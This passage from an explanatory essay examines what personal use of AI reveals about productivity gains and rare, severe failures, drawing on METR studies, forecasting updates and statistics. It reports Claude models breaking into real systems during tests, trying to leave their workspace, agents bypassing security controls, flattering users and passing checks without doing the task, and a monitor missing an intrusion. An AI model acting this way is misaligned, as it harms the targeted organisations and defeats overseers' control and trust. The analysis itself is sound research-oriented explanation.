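Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten jobs that each take an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 15 minutes each, so the total falls from ten hours to seven, a saving of 30%. If the developer keeps three of those four jobs out of the experiment, researchers see seven hours of work fall to six and a quarter, a saving of only 11%.

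Agents also make time harder to record. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and then struggled to say how long the first job had taken.

Some developers turned down paid work because they would have had to do it without AI. One said that going back to the old way was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. These reactions suggest that the developers find AI very useful, but they don't show how much time it saves. People may want to keep a tool because it makes work more pleasant, and many of the developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after a period in which it had apparently slowed them down.

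### Value, speed and lines of code

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers and founders, who had been using AI for programming for an average of 19 months. It asked separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart of her data in ten minutes instead of a day. She made the chart much faster, but if she wouldn't have made it without AI, her work may be hardly any more valuable.

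The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The medians for value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR worded the question. Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The people and the questions differ, so both results can be right, but that trial gives some reason to doubt people's memories of past benefits.

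METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made their estimates more accurate or too cautious, or AI may help less with their kind of work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts could easily be overrepresented.

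Records of what people produce avoid the problem of self-report, but they can miss the extra work that this output creates for others. *Vibe Coding* reports that in a panel of 22,000 developers run by the software company Faros AI, individual output had risen by May 2026, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster. A programmer may correctly notice that she produces more without seeing the extra hours her colleagues spend checking her code.

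In July, METR (2026) used a record of this kind to estimate how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, whose code output had risen eightfold on average. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also read, plan and discuss. METR's calculation uses the share of time that coding used to take (*β*), the speed-up in coding itself (*g*), and how easily coding can replace other work (*σ*). It then finds the overall gain *U* from two equations:

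*U* = [*β* *g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

8 = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ*−1)

Suppose coding used to take a third of a researcher's time. If *σ* is 2, the equations give a fourfold speed-up in coding and a twofold gain in research. As *σ* approaches 1, the speed-up in coding becomes eightfold, but the gain in research is still twofold. The gain in research hardly depends on *σ*, which is useful because nobody knows its value, but it does depend on *β*, the share of time that coding used to take. If that share was half, the gain is about 2.8-fold when *σ* is close to 1.

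The calculation doesn't depend on the researchers' opinions of how much AI helps them, but it assumes that the extra code is worth as much as the old code. In the 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a job to take, yet they took longer to finish.

### Judging one's own work with AI

People misjudge tasks that take a minute as well as programming jobs, whose length and variety make mistakes understandable. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, used 24 small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a short thank-you message. They asked 600 American adults to predict how long the tasks would take, and had 1,001 do them, either alone or with a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

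People expected a task to take 99 seconds alone and 43 seconds with AI, but the actual averages were 94 and 86 seconds. They expected to save 56 seconds and saved 7.5, which could be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, people were slower with AI, taking 70 seconds instead of 60. They had judged their speed without AI well but overlooked the work of using the chatbot. Writing the requests took longer than reading the replies, and 41% of requests were copies of the instructions.

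Those who worked with AI felt that the tasks took less effort, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. This fits the idea that people can mistake ease for speed, as the programmers may have done.

In another experiment, with 592 people, Yu and colleagues tested whether a little experience corrects the mistake. Some participants did two tasks with AI and others did two alone, then everyone chose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Those who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although on average it was. Two tasks in one sitting is very little experience, and some people may have kept using AI out of habit. Still, the experience made their judgement slightly worse, perhaps because people don't learn how long a task takes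 without AI by doing it with AI.

Besides speed, people need to judge how good their work is and how much of the skill behind it is theirs. The title of a paper by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, means that AI can improve people's performance without improving their ability to judge it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites the paper among other work on how AI affects people's confidence. For example, someone whose test score rises from 60% to 75% with AI, but who believes it has risen to 90%, has benefited from the tool but judges their own score less accurately than someone who got 60% and knew it.

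Students can make a similar mistake about what they have learned. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students who practised with unrestricted access to a chatbot didn't recognise that their performance declined in a later exam without it. Practice had gone smoothly, and they couldn't tell how much of that was due to the chatbot. The effect isn't inevitable. The same paper cites a field experiment in which AI improved consultants' creative work, particularly for those who habitually monitored their own thinking.

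*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) links heavy or unreflective use of AI to poorer judgement of one's own work. It suggests that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally makes people stop and check. This is plausible, but people who seldom check their work may also be more drawn to AI.

Large surveys of satisfied users are therefore hard to interpret. Platformer cites a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers in which 92% of daily AI users said they were more productive than their peers. Platformer says some of this boost is probably an illusion but doubts that all of it is, partly because daily users are more likely to pay for the best tools. That seems right, but the survey can't show how much of the reported boost is real.

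### Whether users make better forecasters

No study seems to have compared the accuracy of people's forecasts about AI with how much they use it. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI, and some yearly surveys ask about results that will be known by December. Researchers could add a few questions to these about which AI tools each forecaster uses, for what and how often. They would have to control for general forecasting skill and technical knowledge, since heavy users probably have more of both.

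METR's 2025 trial comes closest to testing whose judgment is more accurate, because people with different kinds of knowledge forecast how much AI tools would change the time developers took to complete tasks. The developers missed the result by 43 percentage points, the machine-learning experts by 57 and the economists by 58. The experts had a detailed description of the trial and an offer of at least $50 for an accurate answer. The developers, who knew the code and had used AI tools before, were the most accurate, but they still expected a speedup when the tools slowed them down. A single result is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that experts are right whenever they disagree with the public. The AI Index reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, compared with 10% for the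 public. It won't be clear which forecast is more accurate until closer to 2030.

Professional forecasters of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the group's members, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. By late 2026 their forecasts looked too slow instead, and Ajeya Cotra's forecasts had looked too slow within seven weeks.

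Impressions of particular models can directly affect forecasts of AI progress. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for when AI could replace human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group changed one setting in its forecasting model because of how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. That could be a sensible use of evidence that no benchmark captures, but the developers in METR's trial got this kind of judgement wrong.

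A clearer test will be Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, since the company's staff use its models before anyone else does. In an earlier Redwood Research post, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside forecaster tried to define the prediction precisely enough to check and gave it about a 6% chance. If it comes true, that will be some evidence that insiders' experience is worth more than outsiders assume. If it fails, their experience may have misled them, or the company may have had other reasons to be optimistic.

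### One laboratory's speed-up and a forecast for everyone

In November 2026, METR's estimate of how much AI was helping Anthropic changed a widely read forecast for the whole field. METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

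Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. (Two to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Most of them had expected superhuman AI researchers well after 2027. They define that milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Now all of them thought it would probably come in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

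There are good reasons to take this evidence seriously. Nobody outside the AI companies had a much better view than METR, which had previously published results that counted against claims of AI speed-ups. METR drew on the performance of models, which people are less likely to misjudge than how fast they are working. It was also confident that the growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. Some of the other methods that Lifland and colleagues tried led to similar dates. The share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated pointed to late 2027, and the speed-ups that staff report pointed to mid-2028.

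One reason for caution is that estimates of the acceleration vary widely. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, the speed-up from AI is about 1.3, which would have surprised the forecasters much less than 1.7, though the 80% is a guess. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest.

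Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic withheld so much of the evidence. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it disagreed with the company on at least one point. It thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

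The alternative methods also depend partly on insiders' impressions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

The effect of exaggerated answers on a forecast depends on whether the exaggeration grows. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the forecasters' favourite method was to take the speed-up in coding, subtract 1, and work out how quickly the remainder doubles. If staff think they work three times as fast and really work twice as fast, the remainder is 2 instead of 1, so the forecast date is one doubling period too early, which may be only months. But if staff exaggerate more as the tools get more impressive,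 the doubling period is wrong too, and the error in the date could be much larger.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the doubled pace seemed to match what had obviously been happening, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong. Programmers in early 2025 would also have found their own supposed speed-up obvious. METR's report is good evidence that Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks has accelerated, but much weaker evidence of how much of that acceleration is due to AI, and weaker still for any particular date.

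### Informal tests and crowd votes

Most people have no access to a company's records and test a new model by trying something on it. Many users type whatever comes to mind, decide whether they like the answer and keep no record, unlike Platformer's journalist, who kept making much the same request. If a new model seems better, these users can't tell whether the model, the request or their own expectations changed.

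Crowd-voted rankings combine many informal tests. On Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a 50-point lead predicts a win rate of about 57%. Hiding the models' names removes one source of bias, and the large number of votes averages out individual luck.

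But the votes measure which answer people prefer, which may not be the right one. A voter who asks how a second home is taxed probably can't check either reply, and may choose the one that is longer, friendlier or more confident. Voters also see one exchange at a time, so they learn little about whether an agent can finish a day's work. And the ranking averages over everyone's requests, so a bookkeeper may be better off with a tenth-place model that reads receipts well.

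Companies could also exploit luck. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each score by about ten points in either direction. The highest of the ten scores will typically be about 15 points too high, and if the company publishes only that one, it will seem to have made progress when it hasn't.

### A fixed set of tasks

The bookkeeper can learn more from 20 of her own tasks than from a ranking, if she keeps them fixed and private. She might choose some receipts, a few letters to clients and several questions about tax categories, including ones that AI has got wrong. Keeping them off the internet reduces the chance that a later model has seen the answers. Before running the tasks, she writes down what counts as success on each one, along with the exact wording, settings and tools.

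She should also write down how likely she thinks the model is to succeed at each task. If she gives every task a 90% chance and the model completes nine of the 20, she learns how good the model is and also that she was overconfident. Without a written forecast, she might remember having expected about half.

She has to judge the quality of some results, such as the letters. A colleague can remove the models' names and shuffle the letters before she marks them, so that she doesn't favour the model she has just paid for. She records every result, including the attempts she considers flukes, and repeats the whole set when a new model comes out.

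Suppose the old model succeeds on nine of 20 tasks and the new one on 15. Seven tasks have gone from failure to success, one from success to failure, and 12 have the same result. A sign test shows how easily this could be luck. It ignores the 12 unchanged tasks and gives the probability that eight changes would split at least as unevenly as seven to one if each were equally likely to go either way. Eight coin tosses can fall in 256 ways. Eight of those give exactly seven heads and one gives eight, and the same is true of tails, so the probability is 18/256, or about 0.07.

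If the models were equally good, she would see a split this uneven about 7% of the time. That is fairly good evidence of improvement, but it narrowly misses the 5% standard that many researchers use. The chance that the new model is better also depends on what she had reason to believe beforehand, so this result doesn't mean that the chance is 93%.

The totals alone wouldn't have told her this. In every row of the next table, successes rise from nine to 15.

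| Tasks that improved | Tasks that worsened | Two-sided probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.15 |

When more tasks change in both directions, the results look more like those of an unreliable tool whose answers vary each time. Testing more tasks helps a great deal, provided they differ from one another. If a user tested 40 tasks, and 14 improved while two worsened, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance would be about 0.004.

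A user who tests every new model has more chances to mistake luck for improvement. If ten releases in a row are no better than the model she already has, one of them could easily appear better by a margin that would arise by luck only 10% of the time. She can guard against this by trying any apparent winner on fresh tasks before she switches.

Even a clear improvement applies only to the user's kind of work, and its size is uncertain. If the new model succeeds on 15 of 20 tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

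Finding out whether AI saves her time is harder. She could copy METR's method by listing her jobs in advance, tossing a coin to decide which to do with AI, and timing them all. But METR needed 246 jobs to estimate the effect to within about 18 percentage points. If her jobs vary as much as the developers' did, 20 jobs would leave a margin of error of about 65 points, and a tool that halved her working time might appear to save none.

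## What ordinary use can show about rare and severe failures

A bookkeeper who tests each new model on the same 20 tasks can find out roughly how often it misreads a receipt. But a disastrous failure that happens once in a million uses will almost certainly not occur in those tests or in the thousands of everyday sessions she has over the following years. Her experience is good evidence about common failures in her own work, but weak evidence about failures that are very rare, need unusual conditions, or harm somebody else.

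### Harms inside and outside a user's view

Users can see some failures on their screens. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted complaints from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents into 23 kinds of failure. They then recruited 73 experienced users, showed each one written examples of five kinds, and asked whether anything similar had happened to them. The table gives the most common and least common answers.

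| What the agent did | Users who had experienced it |
|---|---|
| Gave in to the user against the evidence | 15 of 17 |
| Flattered the user or apologised too much | 13 of 16 |
| Sounded more certain than it should have | 13 of 17 |
| Bypassed a security control | 5 of 17 |
| Passed a check without achieving what the user wanted | 4 of 17 |
| Exposed private information | 1 of 14 |

These figures are rough because each row covers so few people. The failures in the bottom rows may be rare or just hard to see. Participants rated the more severe failures as harder to notice, and an agent that leaks a customer list may leave no trace in the conversation.

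People also forget the failures they do see. Before showing any examples, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying. Nobody mentioned flattery, although most of those who later read an example recognised it. How often people recalled a kind of failure was unrelated to how many had experienced it.

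Overreliance is harder to spot than a wrong answer, because the user who would have to notice it has stopped checking. Users cannot see other harms at all. When somebody uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, its other users do not see that session. An agent may go wrong in the ninth hour of an overnight job, and a person who only gives it ten-minute jobs would not see that failure. A translator knows whether she has lost clients, but not whether translators in general have, or whether AI is the reason. Large-scale loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, has not happened, so ordinary use provides no examples of it.

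People's worries partly follow this division. When Li and colleagues asked Americans what could go wrong with a chatbot in an everyday situation, about 27% of the answers mentioned invented facts and 28% mentioned poor output. Hardly any mentioned malicious use, although it is common in public records of AI incidents. The survey asked most participants to imagine being the user, which may have discouraged them from thinking about what other users might do.

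### What a thousand clean sessions rule out

Suppose a tool has the same probability *p* of failing in each session, and each session is independent of the others. The chance of *n* sessions without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set that chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

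The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean sessions, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. A tool with that failure rate would produce such a record only 5% of the time. The record is evidence against higher rates but does very little to distinguish between lower ones.

| Clean sessions | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance that a one-in-a-million failure would have appeared |
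|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 95% |

One person using the tool ten times a day would need more than 800 years to reach three million sessions. But if people use the tool a billion times in total, a one-in-a-million failure will happen about 1,000 times, and nearly every user can still truthfully report that it has never happened to them.

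*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about much smaller probabilities. If a behaviour is far rarer than one in *n*, *n* samples will almost always contain none of it, whether its probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. At a billion uses a day, a behaviour with a probability of 10^−10 would occur about every ten days, and one with a probability of 10^−20 about once in 270 million years.

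The calculation also assumes that the user notices every failure. If she notices only one in ten, the bound is ten times higher, so 1,000 apparently clean sessions rule out only failure rates above about 3%. A clean record is therefore the weakest evidence about the severe failures that Mittal's participants thought hardest to notice.

### Why more sessions may add little

Real sessions are not independent. If the bookkeeper's 1,000 sessions consist of 20 routine jobs, each repeated 50 times, and the tool treats each job the same way every time, she has run only 20 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 14% instead of 0.3%. A tool that mishandles only 29 February could pass every test on current receipts from 1 March 2024 to 28 February 2028, however many receipts she gave it.

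Failures can also cluster across users, because millions of people use copies of the same model. If a one-in-a-million failure depends on a change to a popular website, the 1,000 failures in a billion uses might all happen on the same afternoon. That could do far more damage than 1,000 failures scattered over a year.

A bigger problem is that ordinary sessions may never include the conditions that cause the failure. Suppose an agent is never dangerous in everyday use but acts dangerously in 30% of sessions in which it has wide access, an impossible task and nobody watching. If one session in 100,000 meets those conditions, a billion sessions will include 3,000 dangerous ones. A person who only asks for recipes could have a million sessions without seeing any sign of this behavior.

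### Conduct that everyday chats had not shown

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident its first search had missed. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts, including training logs, and found no other case as serious.

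Each model's instructions said that it had no internet access and was in a simulated exercise, but a setup error had left the real internet open. The models ran without the protections against hacking that Anthropic adds to its products. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they pursued their task recklessly. It found no goals beyond that task and no attempt to evade oversight.

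Someone using Claude for letters and spreadsheets would have had no reason to expect this. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out an attack. Its own professional testing before release had not warned of misalignment this severe either, so carelessness does not explain why ordinary users would have failed to foresee it.

The frequency of the behaviour depends heavily on the situation. It appeared in seven runs out of 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. But when Anthropic simulated an exercise that a model could not solve within its stated limits, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the transcripts come from many models and tasks, while the simulation used an automated tester that tried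 to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in practice. Still, an average over hundreds of millions of sessions would have been a very poor guide to what Mythos 5 would do in that situation.

Models can also overstep their boundaries outside hacking exercises. Anthropic simulated programming jobs that a model could not finish without going outside its workspace. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, while the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 never did.

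A single run can mislead even someone watching the right situation. In one of the incidents, a model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its surroundings were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on attacking. Someone who had seen only the original run would have thought the model was more cautious than it was.

Staff's experience with Mythos 5 contributed to Anthropic releasing a more troublesome version of it. Anthropic had trained two versions. One had practised on tasks that it could not complete legitimately, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other had not, and staff found it much more usable. Formal tests showed that it behaved only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out that training a mistake, and thinks the omission probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.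 The released version had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions, which may be why staff liked it. They could have been entirely right about which version was better to work with, since a normal working day would not have tested how either behaved after 20 hours on an impossible task.

These incidents are weaker evidence about the products people can buy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that testers had deliberately removed the hacking safeguards in these tests and in a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the institute's test, internet access was intentional.

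### How people weigh rare events they learn about by experience

In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues studied how people choose when they must learn the odds for themselves. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, they gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two options with different payoffs. Half the students read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option, and each press showed one result drawn from that option. This second group could press as often as they liked before making a choice for real money.

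One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took it, compared with 72% of those who learned from the buttons. In the button group, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected.

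Only 25 students in each condition faced each problem, but the results differed in the predicted direction on all six problems, by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who learned from experience acted as if rare events mattered less than their probabilities implied, while those who read the odds acted as if rare events mattered more.

The students with buttons had stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across both options. Small samples tend to contain too few rare events. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of a loss, they will average two losses each, but about 392 will see one or none, 285 will see two and 323 will see more. In the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected.

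Recent results also had more influence than earlier ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half only 59%. A rare event has probably not happened lately, so it has less influence even on someone who has seen it.

*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes an objection by Fox and Hadar, who attributed the underweighting to unrepresentative samples. On that view, a student who has seen seven harmless draws is reasoning sensibly from misleading evidence. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), which covers more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people, supports much of the objection. It found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference between choices based on reading about the odds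 and choices based on experience. But the difference persisted when sampling error was almost eliminated, so people may also weigh the same information differently depending on how they learned it.

The sampling problem alone would be enough to mislead people about AI disasters. Students in Hertwig's experiment often missed "rare" events that had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, and nobody can experience a one-in-a-million event often enough to learn its frequency.

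People may also experience a failure without noticing it. Mittal and colleagues found that users who thought a failure plausible but had not experienced it rated it as harder to notice than did users who had experienced it. Some of the users who reported no experience of the failure may have missed it.

Reading about rare events can mislead people too. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of parents who read that a childhood vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Most doctors have given many vaccinations without seeing a seizure, and worry less. Their confidence is well placed, since the vaccine prevents serious diseases. Similarly, someone who has only read about AI disasters may give them too much weight.

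Climate change is a closer parallel, because researchers were alarmed before most people could see the risk around them. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, argued that people in many regions had little reason to feel afraid based on personal experience. Even farmers and fishermen might not get enough feedback from a year's weather. Climate scientists relied more on statistics and models, and some had seen the changes in the Arctic for themselves.

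Weber also argued that people usually worry too little about unlikely events, but too much just after one happens. For AI, this would mean long periods of complacency interrupted by alarm. A widely reported incident could make people much more worried without being evidence that the underlying rate had changed.

The comparison with climate has limits. Climate scientists had long records of measurements and broadly agreed that the risk was serious. Researchers have no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and they disagree much more about how likely one is. Weber's argument is a good reason not to treat a lack of personal experience as evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that any particular AI danger is real.

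### Forecasting a failure before it happens

A test without failures contains more information than the fact that nothing failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a language model can answer the same request in many different ways. It defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If one of 500 sampled answers is dangerous, the estimated elicitation probability is 0.2%. Someone who asked once would probably have seen a harmless answer and called the model safe.

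The researchers found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests rises in a predictable way as the set grows. If *p*(*n*) is the highest probability expected among *n* requests, then approximately:

−log *p*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

They estimate *C* and *k* from the ten most dangerous requests in a small test. Suppose the highest probability of failure is one in 100 million among 100 requests and one in 10,000 among 1,000. Multiplying the number of requests by ten halves the number of zeros in the odds, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the highest probability will be one in 100 among 10,000 requests and one in ten among 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 requests and saw no failure would still have good reason to expect one after release.

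Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any single request among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is imprecise, but a developer could use it to tell a one-in-a-million danger from a one-in-100 danger, which they could not do from 900 harmless answers alone. Over a wider range of test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

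They also gave models different background instructions and used multiple-choice questions to test whether the models would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of five percentage points. However, a model's multiple-choice answer may not match what it would do with real tools.

A harmful answer can also become likely over many requests, even when the risk from each is small. If 100,000 requests each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

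The largest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many requests as the test, far short of the billions that models receive. More importantly, the method assumes that later requests resemble the test requests. They may not, because attackers change their approach when one fails and users find new uses for a model. The experiments used short exchanges with models from 2024. A forecast from everyday chats would not have predicted intrusions that arose in long, misconfigured hacking exercises. Developers can try to include such situations in their tests, but only the ones they anticipate.

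### "It fails at simple things, so it cannot be dangerous"

Ruth heard a chatbot fail an easy question and decided that warnings about AI were advertising. Her conclusion depends on several assumptions that her session didn't test.

She assumes that a system that fails at easy tasks will fail at hard ones. This is reasonable for people, but AI systems can fail at easy tasks and still succeed at hard ones. In one of the test intrusions, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It attacked anyway, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and the model assumed it was part of the exercise. The model was skilled enough to break in but almost never questioned whether it was allowed to.

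Ruth also assumes that a system must be reliable to be dangerous. An attacker who can recognise a useful result may need only one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, 500 independent attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one success. This applies when attempts take little time or money and failures have no consequences. Unreliability offers more protection when a harmful plan has many steps and one mistake would expose it. With 50 steps and a 95% chance of success at each, the plan would work less than 8% of the time. Her inference has some force against fears about such plans, provided the system can't notice and correct its mistakes.

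Finally, she assumes that harm requires impressive ability, but an unreliable AI can also cause harm when people act on its output or let it take actions they can't undo. Suppose a chatbot answers 50 million questions about medicines in a year and gives a dangerous dose in one of every 10,000 answers, which makes 5,000 dangerous answers. If people catch 90% of them, they still miss 500.

A more accurate chatbot could do more harm if people trust it more and catch fewer of its mistakes. If halving its error rate left 2,500 dangerous answers and people caught only 70% of them, they would miss 750. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why Ruth's low opinion of AI could support strict limits on its use in hospitals just as well as it supports indifference.

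### "It did a week of my work, so catastrophe is near"

Daniel's agent built a shop in just over an hour. Suppose it later completes a full week of his work, he checks the result carefully, and it succeeds just as well on his other projects. He would then have good evidence that it can do his job, but he would need much more evidence to forecast a catastrophe.

Someone who worries about a catastrophe after building a website with an AI agent needs evidence that the agent has the abilities a catastrophe would require. Skill at programming probably carries over to finding software flaws, so his experience is relevant to hacking. His experience is much less relevant to running a laboratory or manipulating an election. He also needs a reason to think somebody would use those abilities to cause a disaster, or that the agent would do so without being asked. His sessions only show how the agent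 behaves for a cooperative user who wants a website.

The safeguards would then have to fail. Anthropic checked whether its protections would have caught the first three test intrusions. The hacking filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and a separate check in its programming tool would have blocked two. A monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the most serious one, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given that reasoning and about half without it. Protections can therefore work well in one place and fail badly in another, and Daniel's successful week did not test any of them.

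The whole chain may be implausible even if each of these steps is plausible. Suppose Daniel is 90% sure that the agent can do his work. If it can, he gives a 50% chance that it has the dangerous abilities. If it has them, he gives a 20% chance that someone or something puts them to catastrophic use within five years, and then a 30% chance that the safeguards fail. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 2.7% for the whole chain.

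That calculation can mislead as well. There may be several routes to catastrophe, and their probabilities add up. A sceptic can also make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and treating each as a separate obstacle. A 2.7% risk is far from a prediction that catastrophe is near, but it is far too high to ignore, since hardly anyone would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. Daniel could reasonably support strong precautions without believing his original conclusion.

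### How far capability bears on risk

Daniel could reply that risk still depends partly on capability. A system that can't find a software flaw can't exploit one, and a system that loses track of its task after ten minutes can't carry out a month-long plan. People who learn from experience that AI can do more than they thought should therefore usually raise their estimate of the risk.

The reply is right, and simple arithmetic shows how much follows from it. For a danger that requires a particular ability:

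probability of harm = probability that the system has the ability × probability of harm if it does

Suppose Daniel thought there was a 30% chance that AI had the ability and a 3% chance of disaster if it did, so he estimated the risk at 0.9%. If his week with the agent raises the 30% to 60%, his estimate should double to 1.8%. But the week has hardly changed the 3%, where most of the uncertainty remains.

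By the same arithmetic, evidence that a system is weak should lower the estimate, as long as the evidence concerns the right system and the right ability. Neither Ruth's riddle nor the half-hour with ChatGPT, after which fewer people in the British experiment saw AI as a threat to humanity, met that condition.

Users can also learn something about the other half of the calculation by watching how an agent behaves when it meets an obstacle. Five of the 17 people Mittal and colleagues asked had seen an agent bypass a security control. Anthropic had reported milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning in its models before it discovered the intrusions. Small incidents can therefore be a warning, though it is hard to judge how serious a warning. Anthropic found mild cases of biased reasoning in the training of several models, but their frequency did not consistently match the models' behavior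 in its more severe tests.

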